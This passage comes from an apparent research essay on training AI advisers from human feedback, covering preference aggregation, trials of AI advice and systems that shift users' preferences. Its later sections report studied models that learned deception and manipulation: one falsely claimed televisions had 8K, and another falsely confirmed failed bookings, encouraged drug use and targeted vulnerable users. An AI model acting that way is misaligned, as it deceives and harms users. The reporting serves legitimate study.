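3. If everyone prefers A to B, it places A above B.
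4. Its order for A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, not on how they rank either against C.

When there are at least three options, the only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide the order. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes that any RLHF method that met all four would have to give all the power to a single rater.

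In the job example, majority voting on each pair breaks the second condition because it produces a cycle. The reward model meets the second condition but breaks the fourth. Adding a fourth reply, made by moving a comma in B, reversed the model's ranking of A and B, though nobody had changed their preference between them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard fitting method and broad generalisations of it also fail other basic tests for voting rules.

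The theorem shows that no method works for every possible set of opinions, but majority voting still gives a good ranking whenever opinions don't form a cycle. The theorem also covers only rankings. Ratings on a slider, like those Kirk and colleagues collected, also show how strongly people feel, though one person's 80 may be another's 60. According to *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), training a language model differs from holding an election in ways that affect how such theorems apply. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless answers, and raters see very few of them.

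### Treating the comparisons as a game

Another response is to give up the second condition and stop asking for a ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, fit a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Because it scores pairs, it can represent a cycle. The researchers then set up a game between two players, each of which chooses how often to give each answer. A player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its answer to the other player's. The goal is a mixture of answers that no rival beats on average:

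π* = the mixture π that maximises the lowest value of P(π preferred to π′) over all rivals π′

When both players use π*, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Let a, b and c be the shares of replies A, B and C in the mixture. A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. The mixture ties with a rival that always gives A if 20c = 30b, because its C's then win as many points as its B's lose. It ties with a rival that always gives B if 30a = 50c. Since the shares add up to 1, the mixture is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. It also ties with a rival that always gives C, since its A's lose 0.5 × 20 = 10 points and its B's win 0.2 × 50 = 10. Always giving B, by contrast, would lose to A by 65% to 35%.

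If one answer beats every other, the mixture contains only that answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends the same solution, known in voting theory as the maximal lottery.

Small changes in opinion also affect the mixture less. If two raters in every hundred move from the second group to the first, the groups become 42%, 33% and 25%. The reward model's favourite then switches from B to A, and a model trained hard on that reward model would switch completely. The mixture changes only from 50% A, 20% B and 30% C to 50% A, 16% B and 34% C.

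In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Swamy, Dann and colleagues show that a single model can find the mixture by playing against itself. The model writes several answers to the same request, a judge compares each pair, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In the job example, a model that mostly writes B shifts toward A, which beats B, then toward C, which beats A, then back toward B. It may keep cycling through the three answers, but the average of all its versions during training approaches the mixture.

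An average of past versions is awkward to store and use, so Munos and colleagues designed a method in which the latest version itself converges, at least in the simplified setting they analyse. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds that simple self-play may be unstable and adds a step to control this. The experimental evidence is more limited than the theory. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on language, and Munos and colleagues tested theirs on summaries judged by a language model.

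### What the mixture leaves undecided

A mixture that no rival beats may still be a poor way to treat people. In the job example, it would give 34.5% of people the reply they like least, compared with 25% if everyone got B. This is one argument for the reward model's choice. The votes can't determine whether it's more important to avoid losing a contest or to avoid giving people their last choice, so a developer has to decide.

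Randomness also seems wrong for personal advice. The person with the job would get questions one day and an instruction to resign another, purely by chance. If the model could find out which kind of help each person wanted, it could give everyone their first choice. The mixture makes more sense where a model can't ask, or where many people should see that more than one opinion exists.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. This saves the majority a small annoyance but does the poorer students a great deal of harm. The game doesn't help, because with only two options the majority's choice always wins and the mixture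 contains nothing else. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Finally, someone has to decide whose comparisons count. If the developer hired more raters from the third group, all the shares would change.

### Leaderboards as a win rate

Public leaderboards already treat preference as a kind of win rate. On LMArena, the best known, visitors write a request, compare answers from two models and vote for one. The site estimates each model's strength from the votes, using the same formula that reward models use, and ranks the models by strength. This has some of the advantages of a game result. The rule is fixed before the vote, anyone can take part, and votes are easy to collect.

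Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that such a ranking imposes one order on preferences that may not have one. Even a model that beats every other model head to head may not rank first. If model X gets 51% of the votes against Y and 51% against Z, while Y gets 90% against Z, then Y ranks first because it averages 69.5% and X averages 51%. A company can also change the order by entering several near-copies of a model, just as adding an extra version of B changed it in the job example.

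One study grouped LMArena votes by the language of the request. For each pair of models, it calculated how often two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because people who wrote in English and people who wrote in other languages preferred different models. Users who wrote in other languages preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash by a substantial margin to Claude Opus 4 Thinking, the stronger model overall. This may be because a model can write better English than Polish, for example, rather than because users' tastes differ. If so, separate rankings for each language would resolve much of the disagreement.

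An ordinary maximal lottery doesn't protect the smaller groups. On the pooled votes, it chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. Khalaf and colleagues therefore look for the mixture that does best in the worst case when the balance between groups may shift. When they allowed any balance, they got a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, it did better for the least satisfied group and slightly worse for the most satisfied. They found a similar trade-off in a second collection of votes, grouped by ethnicity.

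Someone still has to choose the groups for this method. Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena voters by language because the data contained nothing else about them. The mix of requests matters too. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT models did much worse with their participants than on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), where people asked more about coding and practical tasks. A leaderboard position therefore reflects a model's win rate with a particular crowd on a particular mix of requests, and a model could climb by suiting that crowd without becoming more helpful to anyone else.

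### Readers and stories

People should find it hardest to agree about stories. Taste was a cause of disagreement in 14% to 22% of the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, including a pair of recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

But readers share some taste. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of Reddit stories labeled by which one people preferred. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others. The best reward model picked the preferred story 78% of the time, and the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time. If people chose at random, no model could be expected to do better than about 50%. This is good evidence against the claim that no story is better than another, at least if "better" means that readers share a preference for it.

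For comparison, the model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on choices about helpfulness predicted 73% of such choices in its test. The two figures come from different models and data, so they don't show that stories are easier to judge than answers, but they do make it hard to assume that helpfulness is easy to judge and fiction impossible.

It's unclear how much better a model could get at predicting which story a reader prefers. If readers divided 78 to 22 on every pair, 78% would be the best possible score, and the remaining errors would come from differences between people. If readers nearly all agreed, the model would be missing something that they can see. We would need the individual votes on each pair to tell which is true.

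Reddit votes also don't show whether editors or novelists would choose the same stories. A reader's experience is hidden context, like a student's income. Suppose that 90% of voters are casual readers, 70% of whom prefer a story with a surprising twist, and 10% are editors, 80% of whom prefer a quieter one. The twist wins with 65% of the vote, and a reward model trained on these votes learns to favor twists without learning that most editors disagree. A developer who wanted to please editors would have to collect their choices separately.

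A reward model trained on stories written by people may also misjudge stories written by a language model. Fein and colleagues therefore ran an online study with human readers to check their reward models' rankings of newly generated stories. A developer would need to repeat this check as training changed the language model's stories.

### Findings that would move each position

An experiment on vague requests could give the strongest support to the view that a good score can be built. Researchers could take the pairs of answers that divided raters, add the length, technical level and purpose the person wanted, and ask new raters to compare them. If most of the disagreement disappeared, developers could use one score for each clearly stated request. If informed raters remained divided and gave the same verdicts a month later, a single score would impose one group's preferences on the others.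 It would be a more serious problem for this view if majorities often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A among the best answers to ordinary requests, because then no reward model could represent the majority's view.

Stories offer the clearest test for people who doubt that there is a single score. Editors and casual readers could compare the same stories without knowing who or what had written them. If an editor agreed with a casual reader about as often as with another editor, much of the case for separate standards in fiction would fail. If the members of each group agreed strongly with one another but the two groups often made opposite choices, Gallie's rival teams would describe readers well.

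Silver and Sutton would expect people to agree more after acting on the advice. A low kappa among raters wouldn't trouble them if people who had tried two fitness plans agreed on the better one. Their view would be weaker if people who got the same results still disagreed about which plan was better, because measuring the results wouldn't determine a winner.

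## Can the effects of advice be seen in time and traced to it?

Two people who had tried both fitness plans might agree on which was better, but someone first has to find out what each plan did. A heart-rate monitor can show that within weeks, as in Silver and Sutton's health example. The effects of advice about a job are harder to trace. Suppose someone resigns in March after an assistant suggests it, and a year later they earn less, sleep better and quarrel more at home. Their industry may have shrunk since then, the quarrels may have begun before March, and they might have resigned without the advice.

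### The year nobody sees

Let Y(leave) be the person's satisfaction with life a year after leaving, and Y(stay) their satisfaction on the same date if they had stayed. The effect of leaving is Y(leave) − Y(stay), but only one of these values ever exists.

Comparing people who left with people who stayed doesn't give the missing number. In the invented example below, 200 people follow an assistant's advice, and satisfaction is scored from 0 to 10.

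| People | Satisfaction if they stay | Satisfaction if they leave | Advice | Satisfaction a researcher observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with bad employers | 3 | 5 | Leave | 5 |
| 100 with good employers | 7 | 6 | Stay | 7 |

Everyone got the right advice, and the people who left are 2 points better off than if they had stayed. A researcher who sees only the last column finds leavers at 5 and stayers at 7, and may conclude that leaving makes people 2 points worse off. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the employer, affects both the choice and the result. A developer who trained an assistant on this comparison would teach it to advise people to stay in bad jobs.

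Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person to one of two versions of the assistant. With enough people, bad employers, savings and cheerful temperaments spread about evenly between the groups, so a later difference in average satisfaction comes from the assistant or from chance. A trial like this evaluates a policy, meaning a whole way of answering requests. It could show that people who consult version B do better on average, but not whether a particular person was right to resign.

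### How many people, and how long

The size of a trial depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. Researchers express the effect as d, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d, while limiting false alarms to one in twenty, a simple trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

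people in each group, or arm. An effect of 0.3 needs about 175 people in each arm. An effect of 0.05 needs about 6,300, or 12,600 people for one comparison of two versions.

An effect of 0.05 would lift someone from the middle of the population to the 52nd percentile. An average this small can still matter, because averages are often pulled down by many people who ignore advice or would have done the same thing anyway. If one person in four acts differently because of version B, and each of them gains 0.2, the average gain across the arm is only 0.05.

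Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone before the advice as well as after it. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 1,200 people in each arm if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and about 4,700 if the correlation is 0.5. Measurements taken weeks apart are usually more strongly correlated than those taken years apart, so the earlier measurement helps least with outcomes that take longest to appear.

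For a company with hundreds of millions of users, 12,600 people is a small number, and delay is the bigger obstacle. Training can use noisy results, as AlphaZero's did, so it may not matter that with an effect of 0.05, someone who consulted the better version ends up happier than someone who consulted the worse one in only 51.4% of pairs. But AlphaZero learned from its games the same day. If advice takes a year to work, a developer can collect a million results at once but must wait a year for the results of each round of training, so ten rounds take a decade.

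### What trials of advice have found

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of personal advice that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with 2,302 people in Britain. Participants chose a topic from health, careers and relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned them to spend 20 minutes either getting advice on that topic from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o or, as a control group, chatting with the model about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

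Of the people who received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. In the control group, where the chatbot made suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed them. Well-being, measured by combining ten questionnaires, was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the control group straight after the conversation. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). If a unit on this scale is about one standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, the trial makes a benefit much above 0.04 standard deviations unlikely, at least over three weeks.

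Without a control group, the same data would have seemed to show that the advice worked. Among people who received personal advice, those who followed it gained 0.11 more well-being by the follow-up than those who didn't. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about hobbies gained 0.17 more than those who didn't. People who act on suggestions may have been about to improve anyway, or they may be more inclined to report improvement.

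This trial provides little evidence about careers. Few people can change jobs and judge the result within three weeks, and most participants raised fairly minor problems. The researchers also tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published in November 2025, by which time developers had newer models.

A nutrition trial tested whether the messages people prefer also help them more. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to reword the messages of a rule-based chatbot that reports on people's food diaries. Twenty raters preferred the new wording for about 65% of the messages. The team then randomly assigned 81 people to the original chatbot, the reworded one, or a version that also offered counselling. After seven weeks, diets and mood had barely changed in any group. One of 18 comparisons between groups on diet was statistically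 significant, about what chance would produce.

The advice that raters preferred didn't lead to better diets, but this is weak evidence that preferences in general can't predict the effects of advice. With about 27 people in each arm, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.76 standard deviations or larger. The counselling model couldn't see the food diaries, so its advice was generic. The raters also judged only the wording, and better wording alone may do little to change what people eat.

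Some trials do find benefits. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly gave some of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. The rest joined a waiting list. After six weeks, the app's users reported more positive feelings than the other students (d = 0.33), and their loneliness had fallen more. The two groups didn't differ detectably in depression, anxiety or stress.

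Two of the researchers work for the app's developer and a third holds shares in it, though they registered their plans in advance. The choice of control group matters more than these ties. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so the difference between the groups includes the effects of attention and of expecting to feel better, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. Luettgau and colleagues compared advice with a friendly chat, which is a harder test. A developer who wants to use well-being as a score would have to decide which comparison to use.

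Some kind of control group is essential because people often recover on their own. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports on a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who responded a month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 points in the control group. A user who credited the chatbot with the whole improvement would overstate its effect nearly fourfold, and Silver and Sutton's scheme would use that user's report, including the error, as feedback.

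*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, September 2026) examines whether it matters that a chatbot knows the person it advises. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had neither. People found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it as the days passed, whichever version they used, so the team attributes these changes mainly to repeated exposure.

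Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The team had planned for 380 people in each arm, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but far too few to detect one of 0.05. None of the trial's five research questions was about whether participants' relationships improved. Luettgau and colleagues did measure well-being, and found that giving the model personal information raised it by about 0.05 at the follow-up. They could detect such a small effect with about a thousand people in each group because they had measured everyone beforehand.

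Researchers can use records to extend follow-up cheaply. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare trial that tracked patients for three to six months after they used a chatbot. Access to the chatbot made no detectable difference to how often they later saw a doctor, but an effect on the diagnostic tests they received persisted. So researchers can sometimes detect an effect of one exposure to a chatbot months later. A count of tests doesn't show whether the change in testing was good for the patients.

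### What randomisation adds

Two studies of how chatbots affect people's social lives show the difference that randomisation makes. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. People who kept using the chatbots intensively, or kept confiding in them, tended to have lower well-being at the second survey, even after adjustment for well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people.

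The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. But someone who loses friends or a partner during the year may then turn to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. The team measured time with other people only at the second survey, so the data can't show which came first.

Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Much of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original group had left the platform the researchers used to contact them. But those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured but acknowledge that they can't correct for others.

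Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned people at random instead. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and paid them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked the sites. The fourteen-day group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's, and they saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

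The researchers randomly assigned people to give up AI for one day or fourteen, so a recent divorce or a solitary temperament can't explain why one group became less lonely, as it could in the companion study. Dropout can weaken that protection, and about 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar estimates. They had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, and if the true effect is smaller than that, statistically significant results tend to exaggerate it. They found no effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

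The finding is also of limited use for training because it compares life with and without assistants, so it doesn't identify any answer as harmful. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. If AI makes people lonelier mainly by replacing those conversations, a good answer does so as surely as a bad one, and a reward attached to each answer wouldn't reflect the effect.

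### Predicting the long run from the short run

Companies that run websites also want to know about effects that take too long to measure. They often use the surrogate index, a method that the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed. For advice about jobs, it would work like this:

1. Take an existing survey that has followed people for years. Fit a model that predicts a long-term outcome Y, such as life satisfaction after five years, from background facts X and short-term measures S, such as job applications, sleep and savings after three months. The prediction, μ(S, X), is the surrogate index.
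2. Randomly assign new people to two versions of the assistant, and measure only X and S.
3. Subtract the average of μ(S, X) in one arm from the average in the other.

The result, available after three months, estimates the five-year effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions this estimate needs. Assignment in the new trial must be random, given X, and S and X must predict Y in the same way for the new people as for the old. The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once S and X are known, knowing which version someone consulted doesn't help predict Y. This means every long-term effect of the advice has to pass through something the researchers measured at three months. For example, if the advice slowly strains a marriage and nobody asked about the marriage, the index misses the damage.

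*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a subtler failure, in which a hidden cause affects both S and Y. Suppose people in the old survey who felt sure of their decision after three months were 1 point more satisfied five years later than people who felt unsure, but 0.8 of that point came from a confident temperament. A new assistant makes an extra 20% of people feel sure. The index predicts an average gain of 0.20 points, but the true gain is 0.04. If the assistant does this by flattering people into bad decisions, the true effect could be negative.

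The method has worked well in business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with the revenue customers had produced after 18 months. From the second month on, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. But choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the method on 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that faster testing was probably worth the loss of reliability.

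*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run, and that the short-term version of an outcome is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term one. In the Netflix experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months 95% of the time.

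The exceptions are worrying for advice because they often involve quality. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and overtook the comparison group's after three months. Advice that flatters people may be more like clickbait than like an ordinary change to a website. For Pandora, a music service, several ways of estimating long-term effects without an experiment gave biased results, sometimes with the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

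Platforms also have an advantage over advisers because they know which long-term outcome they want, usually revenue or the number of active users. Someone who builds a surrogate index for job advice has to choose the long-term outcome first, and people may disagree about that choice.

### Simulated hindsight

Another way around the delay is to simulate the future. Raters in ordinary RLHF prejudge advice, and the advice itself influences what they expect, since a cheerful answer makes the future look good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show the rater a simulated outcome first:

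1. The assistant answers.
2. A real or simulated user acts on the answer, for example by buying a television.
3. A second model, called a world model, simulates what happens next.
4. The rater sees the outcome and only then judges the answer.

Let U(s) be how well things go for the user if the true state of the world is s. The two methods reward different averages:

reward with foresight = average of U(s) over what the user believes after the conversation

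reward with hindsight = average of U(s) over what the world model believes

The assistant's words can change the user's beliefs, so the first reward can reward the assistant for creating false hopes. If the world model is never given the conversation, the assistant can't change the model's beliefs, and creating false hopes earns no reward.

Liang and colleagues tested this in an imaginary shop. A customer wants a particular feature, such as an 8K television, and only the assistant can see which of three products have it. The customer's true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. If the product has the feature, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customer, the rater and the world model.

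When the researchers trained a small Llama model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training with simulated hindsight raised both satisfaction and true benefit. It also improved the benefit in tests with restaurants and university courses. In an online study, people who used the hindsight-trained model made better choices and were more satisfied.

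This is good evidence that delaying the judgement removes an incentive to mislead, but weaker evidence that anyone can simulate the results of advice. In the shop, a table listed every product's features, so the world model had little to predict. For the person with the job, it would have to predict the labour market, the course of a marriage and the behaviour of a new manager.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do less harm than a rater's errors, because the assistant has no way to influence them. But the assistant can still learn to exploit them, just as it would learn not to pay invoices in a simulated shop whose suppliers ignore unpaid ones. If the world model underestimates how long job searches take, the assistant will learn to recommend resigning, even if it never lies.

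### How accurate are simulated futures?

A world model has to learn how often each outcome occurs, but long-term outcomes are scarce, so a developer might ask judges which of two described outcomes came closer to what happened. The developer could then fit the model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can badly distort the model's probabilities even if every judgement is truthful.

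For example, suppose that half of the people who resign do very well, half do very badly, and nobody does moderately. When a judge compares "moderately" with "very badly", "moderately" is closer to the truth for everyone who did very well and further from it for everyone who did very badly, so it wins half the time. It also wins half its comparisons with "very well", and "very well" and "very badly" each win half of theirs against each other. The formula therefore gives all three outcomes equal scores, and the model puts a third of its probability on an outcome that never happens.

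Shi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle. They calculated the true probabilities by running each push under 80 variations of friction, delay and position. Their language model's estimates of the danger were initially off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. Training it on truthful comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that none of the variations produced.

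The damage to decisions was smaller. The robot lost about 3% of the value of a successful push per decision if it kept its old safety threshold, and under 1% when the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes. Training on the outcomes themselves avoided the distortion, but the outcomes of advice take years to arrive.

The model also failed on an unfamiliar kind of problem before any of this training. When the distance to the edge of the table varied, its error rose to 29 points, hardly better than always giving the same answer. Shi and colleagues studied one simulated task with one small model, so their figures may not apply elsewhere. But a career is much harder to simulate than a cube on a table, and a world model has the least evidence about unusual advice, which is the kind Silver and Sutton most want systems to discover.

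### A trial that could change minds

A large company could run a trial that bears on all three positions. It would randomly assign 63,000 people with questions about work to ten versions of an assistant, 6,300 to each. On the first day, researchers would produce three rankings of the ten versions, one each from raters, rubrics and a world model. A year later, they would collect data on each person's income, working hours, well-being and opinion of the advice.

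The trial would most support Silver and Sutton's view if the measured outcomes clearly differed between versions and ranked them in the same order when the company repeated it. The outcomes could then serve as a usable score, though a slow one. If the outcomes were nearly identical and the estimates precise, as Luettgau and colleagues found over three weeks, the effects of a single conversation would be too small to train on, though the effects of months of conversations might still be large enough.

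If the first-day rankings even roughly predicted the order a year later, that would be the best evidence yet for building a score, since GRPO needs only a ranking. A developer could then train on the quick score and run a long trial occasionally to check it. It would be strong evidence against building one if the raters' favourite version left people worse off than the others, as the model trained on immediate ratings did in the imaginary shop.

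People who doubt that there is a single score would have a stronger case if different outcomes favoured different versions. One version might lead to higher incomes and another to more time at home, with neither group wishing it had consulted the other version. More data would then make the disagreement clearer without resolving it. The doubters' case would be weaker if income, well-being and people's own verdicts all favoured the same version, and if those verdicts were still the same several years later.

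## What happens when the system can change what people want?

People who have used an assistant for a year may judge it by standards it helped to form, whereas a chess program cannot change the rules that determine whether it has won.

Suppose a chess program could talk, and halfway through a game it persuaded its opponent and the arbiter that the first player to lose all their pieces should win. If it then gave all its pieces away, it would lose under the rules everyone accepted at the start but win under the rules everyone accepted at the end. Neither set of rules determines which set should count, so the game no longer has a win condition in the ordinary sense. If a player can change the rules, changing them may be the easiest way to win, and a win is then little evidence of how well anyone played.

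An assistant that changes what its user wants may leave nothing for an auditor to find, because the user sincerely prefers the result. Cheating on a measurement is different. If the agent that runs the shop falsifies the accounts, an auditor can still find the real bank balance.

### A model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Its introductory example is Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than nagging her does. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have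 horrified her at the start.

Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ stands for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next covers the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a turns situation s and person θ into s′ and θ′

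If a system changes what someone wants, the same event can have one value for the person as they were and another for the person they have become. Somebody still has to decide whose evaluation counts, even if the system is told which state the person is in.

A system's ability to change what a person wants doesn't matter if one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, because the system can take that course. Carroll and colleagues use the term normative ambiguity for cases where no such course exists.

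### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy content. Bob dislikes it at first, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. If the system stops showing him the content, he returns to his natural state.

One obvious way to score the system is to let Bob judge each moment as he experiences it. Suppose that doing nothing earns 0. Over H steps, a system that shows him the content every time earns

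−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Influencing Bob loses 100 if the system plans for one step, breaks even over two, and earns 800 over ten. If the system plans for three or more steps, the best policy is always to influence him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks pursue roughly this objective, because a click shows what the user wants when they click.

Bob's natural self would never want to see the content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while his influenced self would always want to see it, even if he stopped being one. No policy in this example is best for both selves, so it is unclear which one the system should follow.

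Most readers will probably side with the natural Bob, which suggests scoring everything by a person's initial preferences. That would protect Bob if he were in his natural state when he first used the system. If he were already a conspiracy theorist by then, the highest-scoring policy would be to keep showing him the content. If he somehow returned to his natural state and objected, the system would score higher by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the preferences used for scoring from time to time may not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same.

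Scoring a system by people's initial preferences doesn't even prevent it from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant scored by this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and would rate every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because its score still depends on his original ambition.

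These numbers are invented, but better ones wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can make the same influence look desirable. Suppose the conspiracy content is replaced with piano lessons. The first lesson is miserable and worth −100, later lessons are a pleasure worth 100 each, and the pleasure fades if the pupil stops. The arithmetic is the same as for Bob, but many people would want the lessons to go ahead.

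### Eight candidate scores

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. For each one, the table shows whose evaluation it uses, what it recommends for Bob over ten steps if he starts in his natural state, and its main weakness.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence him | Rewards making people easier to please |
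| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Influence him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Locks in early preferences and can still push people like Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's at each step, as they would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving people's preferences and can still push Derek |
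| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring later steps | Leave him alone | Overlooks delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
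| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. The system may follow a policy only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Among those policies, it chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, this protects every version of him, but only because the system does nothing.

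Five of the eight objectives keep the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but they would also rule out the piano pupil's lessons. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it either allows both changes or prevents both. A privileged reward can separate them, but only because someone has already judged that the pianist's opinion counts and the conspiracy theorist's doesn't.

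Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that good assistance is possible, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count when someone changes. Societies also live with impossibility results about voting. Developers might therefore aim for acceptable trade-offs instead of a provably best policy. But a single model can repeat the same misjudgement with millions of people, far more than a friend's misjudgement would affect.

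Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. They also depend on the system knowing exactly how a person's preferences will change, which no developer knows. Finding out how often these problems arise requires looking at what happens in practice when systems are trained on people's reactions.

### Training on users' ratings

Users' ratings cost a company nothing to collect and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model gave the thumbs up or down that such users might give, and training made the well-rated replies more likely. The model learned to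 behave badly in all four settings the researchers tried:

- When users in a therapy chat wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks and nudged them towards it.
- When users asked about politics, it strongly agreed with even their most extreme opinions.

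Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad replies. This was least realistic for the therapy chats, so the team repeated that experiment with fewer and fewer such users, until only 2% of all users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice.

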